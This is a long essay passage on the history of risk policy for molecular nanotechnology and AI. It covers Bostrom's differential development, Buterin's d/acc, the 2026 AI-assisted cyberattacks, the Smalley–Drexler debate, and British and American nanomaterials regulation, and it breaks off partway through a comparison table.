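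Freitas's policy advice was more modest. He wanted geostationary satellites to scan the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots, perhaps by extending the systems NASA was already developing to study the climate. He also proposed a long-term research programme to simulate attacks, compare countermeasures, work out how defensive machines could tell friend from foe and eventually design those machines. Sampling on land, at sea and in the air would follow as the technology advanced. He combined these measures with his narrow moratorium on replicators that forage for themselves.

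The combination makes sense because the moratorium took away nothing that honest developers needed, and the surveillance and research were aimed at people who ignored it. The satellites would also have helped climate scientists even if nobody ever built a replicator.

### Factories that cannot run wild

Phoenix and Drexler offered a simpler way to prevent accidents in their 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. In exponential manufacturing, production systems can make more production systems, so capacity keeps doubling. Early proposals relied on tiny self-copying machines, but Phoenix and Drexler argued that an ordinary-looking factory could also do this if it could make the parts for another factory.

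Suppose a desktop factory takes one day to build another, and the owners keep every factory working. After 30 days there are more than a billion. But the number grows only while people supply the factories with electricity, prepared chemicals and instructions. The factories can't move around, feed on natural materials or evolve through small mutations.

The early Foresight Guidelines had added safeguards, such as dependence on a vitamin and encryption, to a machine that might otherwise survive in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler left out the abilities a machine would need to survive there, so their approach didn't rely on those safeguards working. As Drexler explained in Times Higher Education, they also thought that systems without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient. Developers would therefore lose nothing by giving up free-living replicators, and their paper argued that governments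 could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one.

Deliberate misuse remained a problem. Freitas's satellites would be little help against a small workshop making weapons, because it causes no outbreak. Its electricity use might not reveal it either. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a factory making a tonne a day needs a little over a megawatt, which an electricity company would notice. But making one kilogram takes only about 28 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in a day.

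The Institute of Physics announced Drexler's paper with the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths", although he considered grey goo a less serious danger than others. He complained in Times Higher Education that talk of it had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

### Choosing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, turned the idea of building defences first into a general policy, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

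Bostrom thought people would probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban could be watertight. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if it releases a replicator. Governments could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

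Bostrom was willing to enforce this approach with military force, though it may sound gentler than a ban. Like Drexler, he expected dangerous replicators to come before active shields, so assemblers would have to be kept out of the wrong hands for a time. He proposed temporary limits on their use, thorough monitoring and pressure on any country that refused to join. If persuasion and threats failed, he would have accepted a pre-emptive attack, even on a country that had not used violence. Once attack is easier than defence, somebody has to restrict the means of attack as well as speed up the defence.

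It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Bostrom considered a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, but still counted it as an advantage when a "responsible" country made it, and most governments would call their own country responsible.

### One gamble or two

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, people will probably build it eventually and have to face its risks anyway. A friendly superintelligence could protect them from the misuse of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive its dangers before facing those of superintelligence. He concluded that overall risk seemed lowest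 if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that nanotechnology has a 10% chance without a superintelligence to help and a 1% chance with one.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 90% × 80% | 72% |
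| Superintelligence first | 80% × 99% | 79% |
| Superintelligence first, but it gives rivals assemblers and raises the nanotechnology risk to 15% | 80% × 85% | 68% |
| Superintelligence first, but haste raises its own risk to 30% | 70% × 99% | 69% |
| Nanotechnology first, and it hastens superintelligence, raising that risk to 30% | 90% × 70% | 63% |

The first two rows contain Bostrom's argument. The risk from superintelligence is the same in both, so they differ only in that nanotechnology is safer when superintelligence comes first.

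The argument can fail if the first technology speeds up the second. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly. In 2002 he counted this as an advantage because it would shorten the interval between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. That is plausible if a single friendly system is in charge and builds the defences first. But if several rival states or companies have superintelligent systems that follow orders, each could get assemblers years earlier than it otherwise would. In the third row, this makes developing superintelligence first the worse choice.

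The opposite order has a similar problem. Molecular manufacturing could produce very powerful computers, which might make superintelligence possible before anyone knew how to make it safe. This risk, in the last row of the table, supports Bostrom's argument. Which order is safer depends on which of these effects is larger.

Bostrom asked for both speed and great care, but the two may conflict. With the original numbers, developing superintelligence first is worthwhile only if hurrying raises its risk to no more than about 27%.

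The comparison also assumes that nanotechnology will arrive first if superintelligence doesn't. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler, so the realistic alternative to hurrying AI was to have neither technology for longer. Suppose delaying superintelligence leaves only a 5% chance that assemblers arrive before it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 78.8%, compared with 79.2% for going as fast as possible. Delay would become the better choice if it gave researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 19.5%.

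### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a newer version of defence-first development in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, and said the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect others than to harm them, such as better air filtration, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge information online.

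Bostrom had been willing to let a powerful coalition impose order during the dangerous period, but Buterin worried more about what such a coalition might do with its power. He argued that where defence is easy, people can stay safe without handing control to a central authority. Relying on defence in this way avoids one of the main dangers of Drexler's plan, in which everyone depends on the leading force to behave well.

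Building defences first leaves open what to do if the defences are late. Buterin addressed that problem in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He preferred to begin with legal liability, but in case that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Like Freitas and Bostrom, he wanted a way to hold back the danger while people worked on defences.

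### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer security is a practical test of these ideas, because both attackers and defenders can use AI to find flaws in software. In July 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a plan for defensive AI agents, according to Futurescot. The agents would be much like Drexler's active shield, but made of software. "Red" agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses, while "blue" agents would detect and contain attacks at machine speed.

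Defenders seemed to have a head start. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, had warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers responded by fixing flaws at record rates. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October alone. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws.

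Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It found that attackers were using software that directs AI agents to break into computer systems, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and established good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

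The defenders therefore already knew how to stop these attacks, but many organisations had not acted on that knowledge. In Drexler's plan, the leading force would build a shield that protected everyone, but in computer security each organisation has to install its own patches, replace its old equipment and find its forgotten passwords. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed years of "tech on the cheap".

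David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, had explained in September why defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon (2026), in *One does not simply defend agentically*, quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker needs to know whether a method works, but a defender who lets an AI agent change a hospital's network also needs permission from the people who run the hospital, who will want to know what happens if the agent makes a mistake. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported Chismon's conclusion that attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

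The attackers' software also shows how hard it is to speed up only defensive technology. Its developers originally designed it for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Someone following Bostrom's or Buterin's advice in 2025 might well have funded such a tool as a defence.

The attacks were noisy, though, which helps defenders. Agents that try everything very quickly are easy to detect, much as Freitas's fastest replicators would be detectable by their heat. The NCSC warned that this might change if future tools were designed to prioritise stealth. A stealthy agent would probably have to work more slowly, but nobody can calculate how much more slowly, as Freitas could for replicators using a physical law.

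Attackers' capabilities are also still improving. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and install patches within hours.

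Patching that quickly has its own dangers, because an organisation that installs every patch within hours has little time to test them first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. It was a mild example of what Joy had feared from active shields, that a defence could damage what it was meant to protect.

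## How long-term risk left official nanotechnology policy

The treaties, guidelines and shields proposed in the nanotechnology debate all assumed that somebody could eventually build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, argued that this would never happen. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. If he was right, governments could fund nanotechnology without worrying about replicators.

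Smalley had once been on good terms with Drexler's circle. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had got him started in the field. In 1997 he gave the keynote speech at the Foresight Institute's conference in Palo Alto, attended by 325 enthusiasts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his best-known case against assemblers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. He asked how soon people would see Drexler's tiny robots and replied, "The simple answer is never." Finney's mailing-list post *Re* (2001) reproduces the main steps of Smalley's argument.

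The electrons that hold an atom in place respond to all the atoms around it, so a robot that adds an atom also disturbs its neighbours. Smalley reasoned that the robot would need a separate arm for each atom involved, which he thought meant five to 15 atoms in an ordinary reaction. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across. A cube of diamond that size contains only about 176 atoms, so there is no room for ten or so arms that are themselves made of atoms. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.

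Richard Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was that a nanoscale robot's arm would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the robot would often be unable to release the atom in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring together reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Freitas and Merkle developed this reply the following year. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and move the other with a single tool. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can move single atoms and molecules.

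Stickiness rules out some reactions, but not all. A tool can release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Freitas and Merkle also cited the ribosome, which builds proteins without being hindered by "fat fingers" or "sticky fingers."

The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can assemble molecules precisely. It is weaker evidence that Drexler's factories would work, because it makes flexible chains in water, while he wanted to make stiff solids such as diamond in a dry machine.

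### The exchange of December 2003

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed Drexler's letter on 1 December 2003 with a reply from Smalley and another letter from each man. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the four letters.

Smalley took Drexler's letter as an admission that the kind of finger Smalley had described was impossible. He agreed with Drexler that a machine with tools like enzymes and ribosomes could do precise chemistry. But he thought enzymes worked only in water, and living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. A machine that relied on enzymes therefore could not make most of what modern industry uses. If Drexler meant an equivalent of enzymes that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, because it would be a large area of chemistry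 that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at a chosen place and angle. Because molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would not start. He thought each device, with suitable molecules, could carry out around a million reactions a second about as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the calculations and asked for an independent scientific review.

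Smalley was not persuaded that positioning molecules was enough to control a reaction. During a reaction, all the atoms involved have to move through a particular sequence of arrangements, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that engineers could choose other molecules or conditions when a reaction failed, but Smalley expected very few of those choices to work.

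Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students in the Houston area and read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the essays assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

### What the two men established

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's objection applied to a machine that grips every atom separately, which Drexler had not proposed, although Drexler's 1986 calculation of atoms placed per second made his proposal easy to misunderstand. Smalley was also wrong to treat Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea could not work.

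Smalley's question about the list of reactions was much better. General principles can't settle it, because someone has to find the reactions and test them. The Foresight Institute published the verdict of Chris Phoenix, who later co-wrote with Drexler, that Smalley had "failed to show" why molecular manufacturing could not work. That was true, but it did not show that it could work. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that one feasible design would prove their case, while Smalley had to rule out every possible design, but they had no design that anyone had built.

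The 2026 experiments by CBN Nano Technologies have since shown that a mechanical tool can add carbon to silicon without enzymes or water. This contradicts Smalley's strongest claims, but it doesn't show that his list is long. Even at the best reported success rate for placing carbon, 97% per step, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without an error only about 5% of the time. A machine that placed a billion atoms one by one, with no way to correct mistakes, would need an error rate below about one in 1.4 billion to have an even chance of getting them all right. Drexler's designs could tolerate more errors than this because they allowed for some faulty parts, but nobody has shown how to get close to the necessary rate.

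### The federal programme

American science agencies began informal talks about a shared nanotechnology programme in the mid-1990s, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for 2001. Congress gave it about $20.9 billion between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

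In an official report on the initiative's effects on society, Smalley called self-replicating robots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and wrote that people should not let this "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*). He then urged that the initiative go ahead.

The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine printed the debate. Congress authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. (An authorisation sets a limit, and Congress decides separately how much to spend.)

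| Agency | Authorised, 2005–2008 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $1,734 million |
| Department of Energy | $1,459 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $307 million |
| NASA | $154 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $25 million |

Congress addressed distant risks. It required the study of responsible development to cover self-replicating machines and other concerns raised in the Foresight Guidelines, as well as the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and develop AI. Elsewhere in the Act, it told the programme to consider the ethical and social issues of AI "which exceeds human capacity".

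Congress, though, asked about the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules drift at random until they fit together, as water molecules do when they form ice. Molecular manufacturing would not rely on such chance meetings, so a study could find self-assembly entirely feasible without addressing Drexler's proposal. The Foresight Institute's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* relayed commentators' complaints that Congress had left out the most important subject.

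### The 2006 review

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, carried out both studies. Its committee quickly answered the question in the Act. Self-assembly was feasible, since manufacturers already used it to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors.

The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision. It found no fundamental barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. If chipmakers kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years, they would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. But the committee saw a "vast gulf" between the slow experiments of the time and mass production.

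The National Research Council was more cautious about Drexler's factories. To make large objects, the factories would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost no wasted energy. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. The Council therefore concluded that nobody could reliably predict the reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems might achieve. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The comparison implies that Drexler's analysis was serious but that practical results might be decades away.

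The committee did not endorse Smalley's "never". It favoured funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term theory, and suggested small studies to test the main principles. Drexler finally had an outside review of his ideas, and its recommendations were a reasonable next step for an unproven technology.

The committee paid much less attention to the long-term risks in its other study. Although Congress had listed self-replicating machines first, the committee concentrated on current research into health, safety and the environment, which was mostly about the toxicity of nanomaterials. Presidential advisers had already defined the potential risks that federal safety research should address as those from "exposure" to nanotechnology products and their by-products. That definition excluded an arms race, though it might have covered an escaped replicator.

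*Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016) records that the programme's safety budget grew from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. That year it was about 5% of the $1.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology research.

### Did scientists dismiss the risk to protect their funding?

Drexler told Smalley in an open letter, "You apparently fear that my warnings of long-term dangers will hinder funding". Freitas and Merkle wrote that calling assemblers impossible "conveniently eliminates" any worry about nanotechnology weapons.

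There is good evidence that Smalley cared about the effect on the programme. In the same short statement, he dismissed replicators and asked for the initiative to continue. Baum reported that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support. Smalley also had an interest in the outcome because, according to MIT Technology Review, he directed a new $33 million centre for nanoscale research at Rice.

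Others in the field were nervous too. Bosso, a political scientist who reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on how to govern nanotechnology, found that those from 2003 to 2005 repeatedly mentioned genetically modified food. These scholars feared that an alarmed public might reject nanotechnology as well. In 2004 Kristen Kulinowski, also of Rice University, warned that researchers who ignored public concerns did so at their own peril.

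Fear of a public backlash helps to explain which risks received attention. An agency can show that it is acting responsibly by paying for toxicity tests and publishing the results. It can't run such tests on a machine that may never exist, so it can reassure people only by telling them that the machine won't be built.

The promise of molecular manufacturing also attracted money, so fear of losing money doesn't fully explain why long-term risk left official policy. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's vision in mind rather than products like stain-resistant trousers. It criticised Mark Modzelewski, who ran the industry's trade association, for dismissing that vision as fantasy while benefiting from the excitement it created. Umbrello and Baum, citing the social scientist Cynthia Selin, similarly write that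 the prospect of molecular manufacturing was central to establishing the field, and that researchers later played it down in favour of more modest goals. If this is right, scientists had a reason to keep the excitement that molecular manufacturing had created while disowning the idea itself, because it also caused fear.

The rival explanation is that the scientific case was weak. Drexler had published calculations and designs, but he had no working device and no experimental programme. He admitted that separate science projects could not achieve molecular manufacturing, which would require a coordinated engineering project. Agencies that award grants to individual laboratories would have had trouble funding such a project even if they had wanted to. Scepticism also existed before there was a federal initiative to protect. Ten years before the initiative, Whole Earth Review (1990) published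 a critique that called nanotechnology "a mind set, an ideology".

Bosso suggests a further reason, which is that neither citizens nor governments are good at planning for a distant future that may never happen. Nanomaterials raised problems like those of earlier chemicals, such as pollution and workers' exposure, and regulators already had laws and routines for handling them. Officials may have neglected replicators simply because it was nobody's job to deal with them.

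Weak evidence is probably enough to explain why agencies did not fund assemblers, but not why Smalley declared them impossible. The National Research Council looked at much the same evidence and found that it could not tell whether assemblers were possible. Smalley plausibly used stronger language because he was concerned about public support, though he may also just have been a confident chemist. His detailed questions about water and enzymes suggest that he believed what he wrote.

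Smalley's motives are not evidence about whether he was right about the chemistry. His opponents also had interests. Freitas and Merkle worked for a company that hoped to build assemblers. Drexler wanted the government to pay for research and used the danger as an argument for it, telling Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous work by the United States and its allies "imperative".

James Pethokoukis may therefore be partly right to suggest that fear kept the programme away from molecular manufacturing. But the fear Smalley expressed was that the public would be frightened, and he did not think there was any machine to be afraid of.

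### Possible, near, or worth preparing for

People in this dispute often gave one answer to three separate questions.

| | Is it possible? | Is it near? | Should anyone prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | No | Never coming | No, and the warnings do harm |
| Drexler | Yes | Only after several stages of engineering | Yes, beginning with a scientific review and more research |
| National Research Council | Nobody could yet tell what such systems would achieve | Most researchers thought it too early to predict | Fund experiments; concentrate safety work on current materials |

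If assemblers are impossible, there is no need to ask when they might arrive or whether to prepare for them. But a technology can be possible and still be a century away, and even one that is far off or unlikely to work can justify some preparation.

Smalley himself sometimes made the more moderate argument. In remarks quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators*, he called runaway robots a silly concern "at the moment". He said that positioning atoms would not be "simple and overnight", so people would have time to notice dangers and deal with them. This claim about timing could be correct even if assemblers are possible.

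Waiting for a clear sign of danger is safe only if the sign leaves enough time to prepare. If defences take 15 years to develop and the sign comes five years before anyone can misuse an assembler, defenders who wait for it will be ten years late. If it comes 20 years before, they can safely wait. Drexler's 1986 account of engineers who design weapons before they have an assembler suggests a short warning, while his 2003 account of slow progress through several generations of machinery suggests a longer one.

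The sceptics have so far been more accurate about timing. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated replicator, a set of wooden blocks, and the first automatic one, made of Lego. Biologists had assembled living amoebas from the parts of others in the early 1970s, and adding 45 years to that gave a date of 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler or nanofactory. Two examples are a very poor basis for a forecast, and this one failed. Freitas and Merkle did say that the date depended more on funding than on technical difficulty, and the large research effort they wanted never happened. The failed forecast therefore shows that assemblers were not close under the funding they actually received, but not that they are impossible.

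Preparing for molecular manufacturing also has drawbacks. Studying it diverts attention from existing products, as Nordmann, Rip and Grunwald complained, and may make speculation seem more credible than it is. In reply, Umbrello and Baum cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who argued that an unlikely technology can deserve attention if its effects would be large enough. She also argued that a young field is easier to steer, because fewer institutions and careers depend on it. But people also know least about a technology when it is young, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

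These arguments support a small effort better than a large one. The experiments the National Research Council suggested would have helped show whether assemblers were possible, and steady progress would have given some warning that assemblers were getting closer. The experiments would also have brought the technology nearer, which is a reason to pair them with research on safeguards.

In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing, unlike AI, had no technical research agenda for its safe development. He wanted policy discussions to start early, but found it hard to imagine them gaining political support until more people believed the technology was feasible.

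## The nanomaterials moratorium that was refused and what replaced it

Unlike molecular manufacturing, nanomaterials were clearly feasible. By 2002 companies were selling sunscreens and coatings that contained them, so a campaign for a moratorium threatened existing businesses, and governments had to respond to it.

### What the ETC Group wanted to stop

The ETC Group had spent years campaigning against genetically modified (GM) crops, and Britain had recently had a three-year moratorium on growing them commercially. Scientific American's *Nanotech* reported that some of the groups that had warned about GM food were turning to nanotechnology.

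In July 2002 the ETC Group asked for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" and a transparent global process to evaluate their effects on health, the environment and society. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002), the group's evidence came from a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where speakers said that nanoparticles had been found in the livers of laboratory animals, could enter living cells and might reach the food chain carried by bacteria.

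These were reasons for concern, though nobody had shown that the particles had injured anyone. The ETC Group had a stronger argument about regulation. *The Big Down* (2003) pointed out that many of the new products were nano-sized versions of conventional compounds, so regulators saw no need to examine them. A company could take a powder that regulators had approved years earlier, make it much finer and sell it without new tests, even though the whole point of making it finer was to change how it behaved.

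By April 2003 the ETC Group could also cite two studies in which carbon nanotubes seemed to damage the lungs of mice. In *Size Matters!* (2003), it complained that nanoparticles were already in sunscreens for infants and that no government in Europe or North America had rules to protect workers or customers from them.

The group widened its demand over these months. The 2002 version covered only new commercial production, so existing sunscreens would have stayed on sale and research laboratories would have stayed open. The April 2003 version was a mandatory moratorium that also covered synthetic nanomaterials made in laboratories, to last until governments had adopted good practice for research. This wider halt would have hindered safety research, because toxicologists cannot test a nanoparticle that nobody may make. The group presumably meant laboratories to restart once they followed the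 new practices, but it never specified what a company would then have to show before it could sell a product.

The ETC Group was even stricter about molecular manufacturing. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the full text of *The Big Down* proposed shutting down all research and development in that field. A later ETC Group summary adds bans on "self-assembling nanomaterials" and on patents for nanoscale technologies. Read literally, the first ban would cover the membranes that manufacturers were already making by self-assembly.

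The Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* carried the label "ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept." This was a little unfair, since the group calling for the moratorium wanted governments to ask the questions during it. Industry officials told reporters in January 2003 that the group had raised important questions but drawn the wrong conclusions from them.

### Prince Charles and the grey goo headlines

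The public heard about toxic particles and grey goo at the same time. On 24 January 2003, five days before the ETC Group released *The Big Down*, the campaign website GMWatch circulated the group's announcement with a *Daily Mail* story about runaway replicators, under the heading *Nanobiotech comes alive!/Greygoo Armageddon* (2003). In April, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles, already a major figure in the argument over GM food, was worried about nanotechnology, and one headline described him as launching a crusade against "grey goo" science.

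The Prince rejected this account in a July 2004 newspaper article. He wrote that he did not believe self-replicating robots would devour the planet and that such ideas belonged in science fiction. He was asking for more attention to the risks of the materials that companies were already making.

The confusion made the moratorium easier to dismiss. A scientist could truthfully say that nobody was building replicators, and a listener might conclude that sunscreen was nothing to worry about. The ETC Group was partly responsible, because it had put both subjects in the same report and wanted to stop both. But the headlines probably also helped the group to be heard. In June 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned an independent study from the Royal Society, the national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The headlines may not have been the only cause,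 since an official task force on regulation had warned in January 2003 that people were likely to raise concerns about nanotechnology, according to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* (2005).

### Why the academies said no

Ann Dowling, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cambridge, chaired the working group. Its members included natural and social scientists and people from two public interest groups. They published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in July 2004.

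Most nanotechnology involves tiny structures that stay fixed in place, such as the features on a computer chip or the coating on a self-cleaning window. The academies saw no new health risk in these. They worried almost entirely about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are "free", meaning loose enough to be inhaled or to wash into a river. They thought some of these were probably more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same substance, and they found almost no evidence about what the particles did in the environment.

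They concluded that there was no case for a general moratorium, provided that the government tightened its regulations and paid for the missing research. They recommended several narrower restrictions:

- Factories and laboratories should treat free nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous and try to keep them out of waste.
- Nobody should release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.
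- An independent scientific committee should assess the safety of each nanoparticle ingredient before companies could use it in consumer products, and labels should list it.
- Regulators should treat the nanoparticle form of a known chemical as a new substance.

The academies were closer to the ETC Group than their conclusion suggests. Their second restriction was a moratorium on one use. Their third would have kept each new ingredient off the market until somebody had tested it, which is what the campaigners wanted for the whole industry. The main difference was that the academies' restrictions would end separately for each material, whereas the campaigners would have made every company wait for a global process. Under the academies' plan, companies could also end the wait by producing data that satisfied the committee.

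They put self-replicating machines in an annex, where they reported no evidence that anyone could build them in the foreseeable future.

Both sides could find support in the report. Corporate Watch (2004), a British campaign group, accused Lord Sainsbury of hoping to "park" the controversy by getting eminent scientists to declare nanotechnology safe. It thought the plan had backfired and that the academies had vindicated the critics.

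### The government's answer in 2005

In its February 2005 response, the government agreed that free nanoparticles were the priority and promised an immediate programme of research into their toxicity and human exposure to them. It set up groups of officials to coordinate the work and accepted independent reviews after two and five years. Lord Sainsbury wrote that the technologies were at an early stage, so there was time to get things right without overburdening industry with regulation.

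The government did not fund the dedicated research centre that the academies had proposed, which would have cost £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. The first independent reviewers reported in March 2007 that toxicity research had made too little progress. They blamed the government for waiting for scientists to propose projects instead of commissioning the work it needed.

The academies had opposed a moratorium only if research and regulation went ahead. By 2007 the government had followed the part of their advice that suited industry and was behind on the rest. It did respect the narrow halt on using free nanoparticles to clean up pollution, which Britain treated as a voluntary moratorium. Researchers who wanted to clean groundwater with iron nanoparticles were still describing it as an obstacle years later.

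### Britain asks companies to report

Regulators needed to know which nanomaterials companies were making before they could decide which ones to control. In March 2006 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) proposed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme. Defra sent the plan to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies, including 15 from industry and eight from civil society groups.

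Under the final design (Defra, 2006), companies, importers, universities and waste handlers could send in whatever they already knew about their free engineered nanomaterials for two years from September 2006. The scheme set no minimum quantity and covered materials with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres, twice the usual limit, because some particles larger than 100 nanometres also behave in new ways. Defra provided a long form but didn't expect anyone to complete all of it, and didn't ask for new animal tests. It promised to keep the data confidential unless the owner agreed otherwise, and to publish general updates every three months.

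Several of the groups that replied wanted Defra to make reporting compulsory. Defra answered that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion. But the scheme was meant to collect evidence, and companies held most of it. If they did not share it, the government would still lack the grounds to demand it. Defra could get some evidence from its own toxicity research, but that research could not show what was in a particular factory.

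Civil society groups thought the approach was too weak. They wanted to keep free nanomaterials out of the environment until there were procedures for judging the risks, and two respondents complained that Defra had effectively ignored the idea of a moratorium. Defra replied that it needed evidence before it could regulate. The two sides disagreed about who should bear the burden while the risks were unknown. Companies would lose sales under a moratorium while scientists investigated, whereas Defra's approach kept the products on sale and left workers and customers to bear any risk.

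The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the scheme as long as it did not delay the research they had asked for. They advised the government to make the scheme compulsory promptly if few companies took part.

The UK's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials had received only six submissions by April 2007, according to *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007). Defra said then that companies were preparing more, but only five arrived over the next year and a half. Technology Law Source (2008) reported that Defra's officials had received nothing new in the most recent quarter and recommended explaining the scheme's aims and data requirements more clearly. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that Defra also helped pay for a telephone survey to find out more about the companies.

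### The American programme

American law left a gap much like the one the ETC Group had described. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical. EPA judges whether a chemical is new by its molecular identity, regardless of particle size. Titanium dioxide particles 20 nanometres wide are therefore legally the same substance as the pigment in white paint. EPA does count carbon nanotubes as new, because their structure differs from that of graphite.

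In January 2008, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) invited companies to help supply the missing data. Companies that joined the Basic Program would send in existing information about their materials within six months. Those in the In-Depth Program would also plan new tests with the agency and pay for them. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

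EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records a much better response than Britain's.

| Scheme | Date of count | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 2007 | 6 submissions: 4 from industry, 2 from universities |
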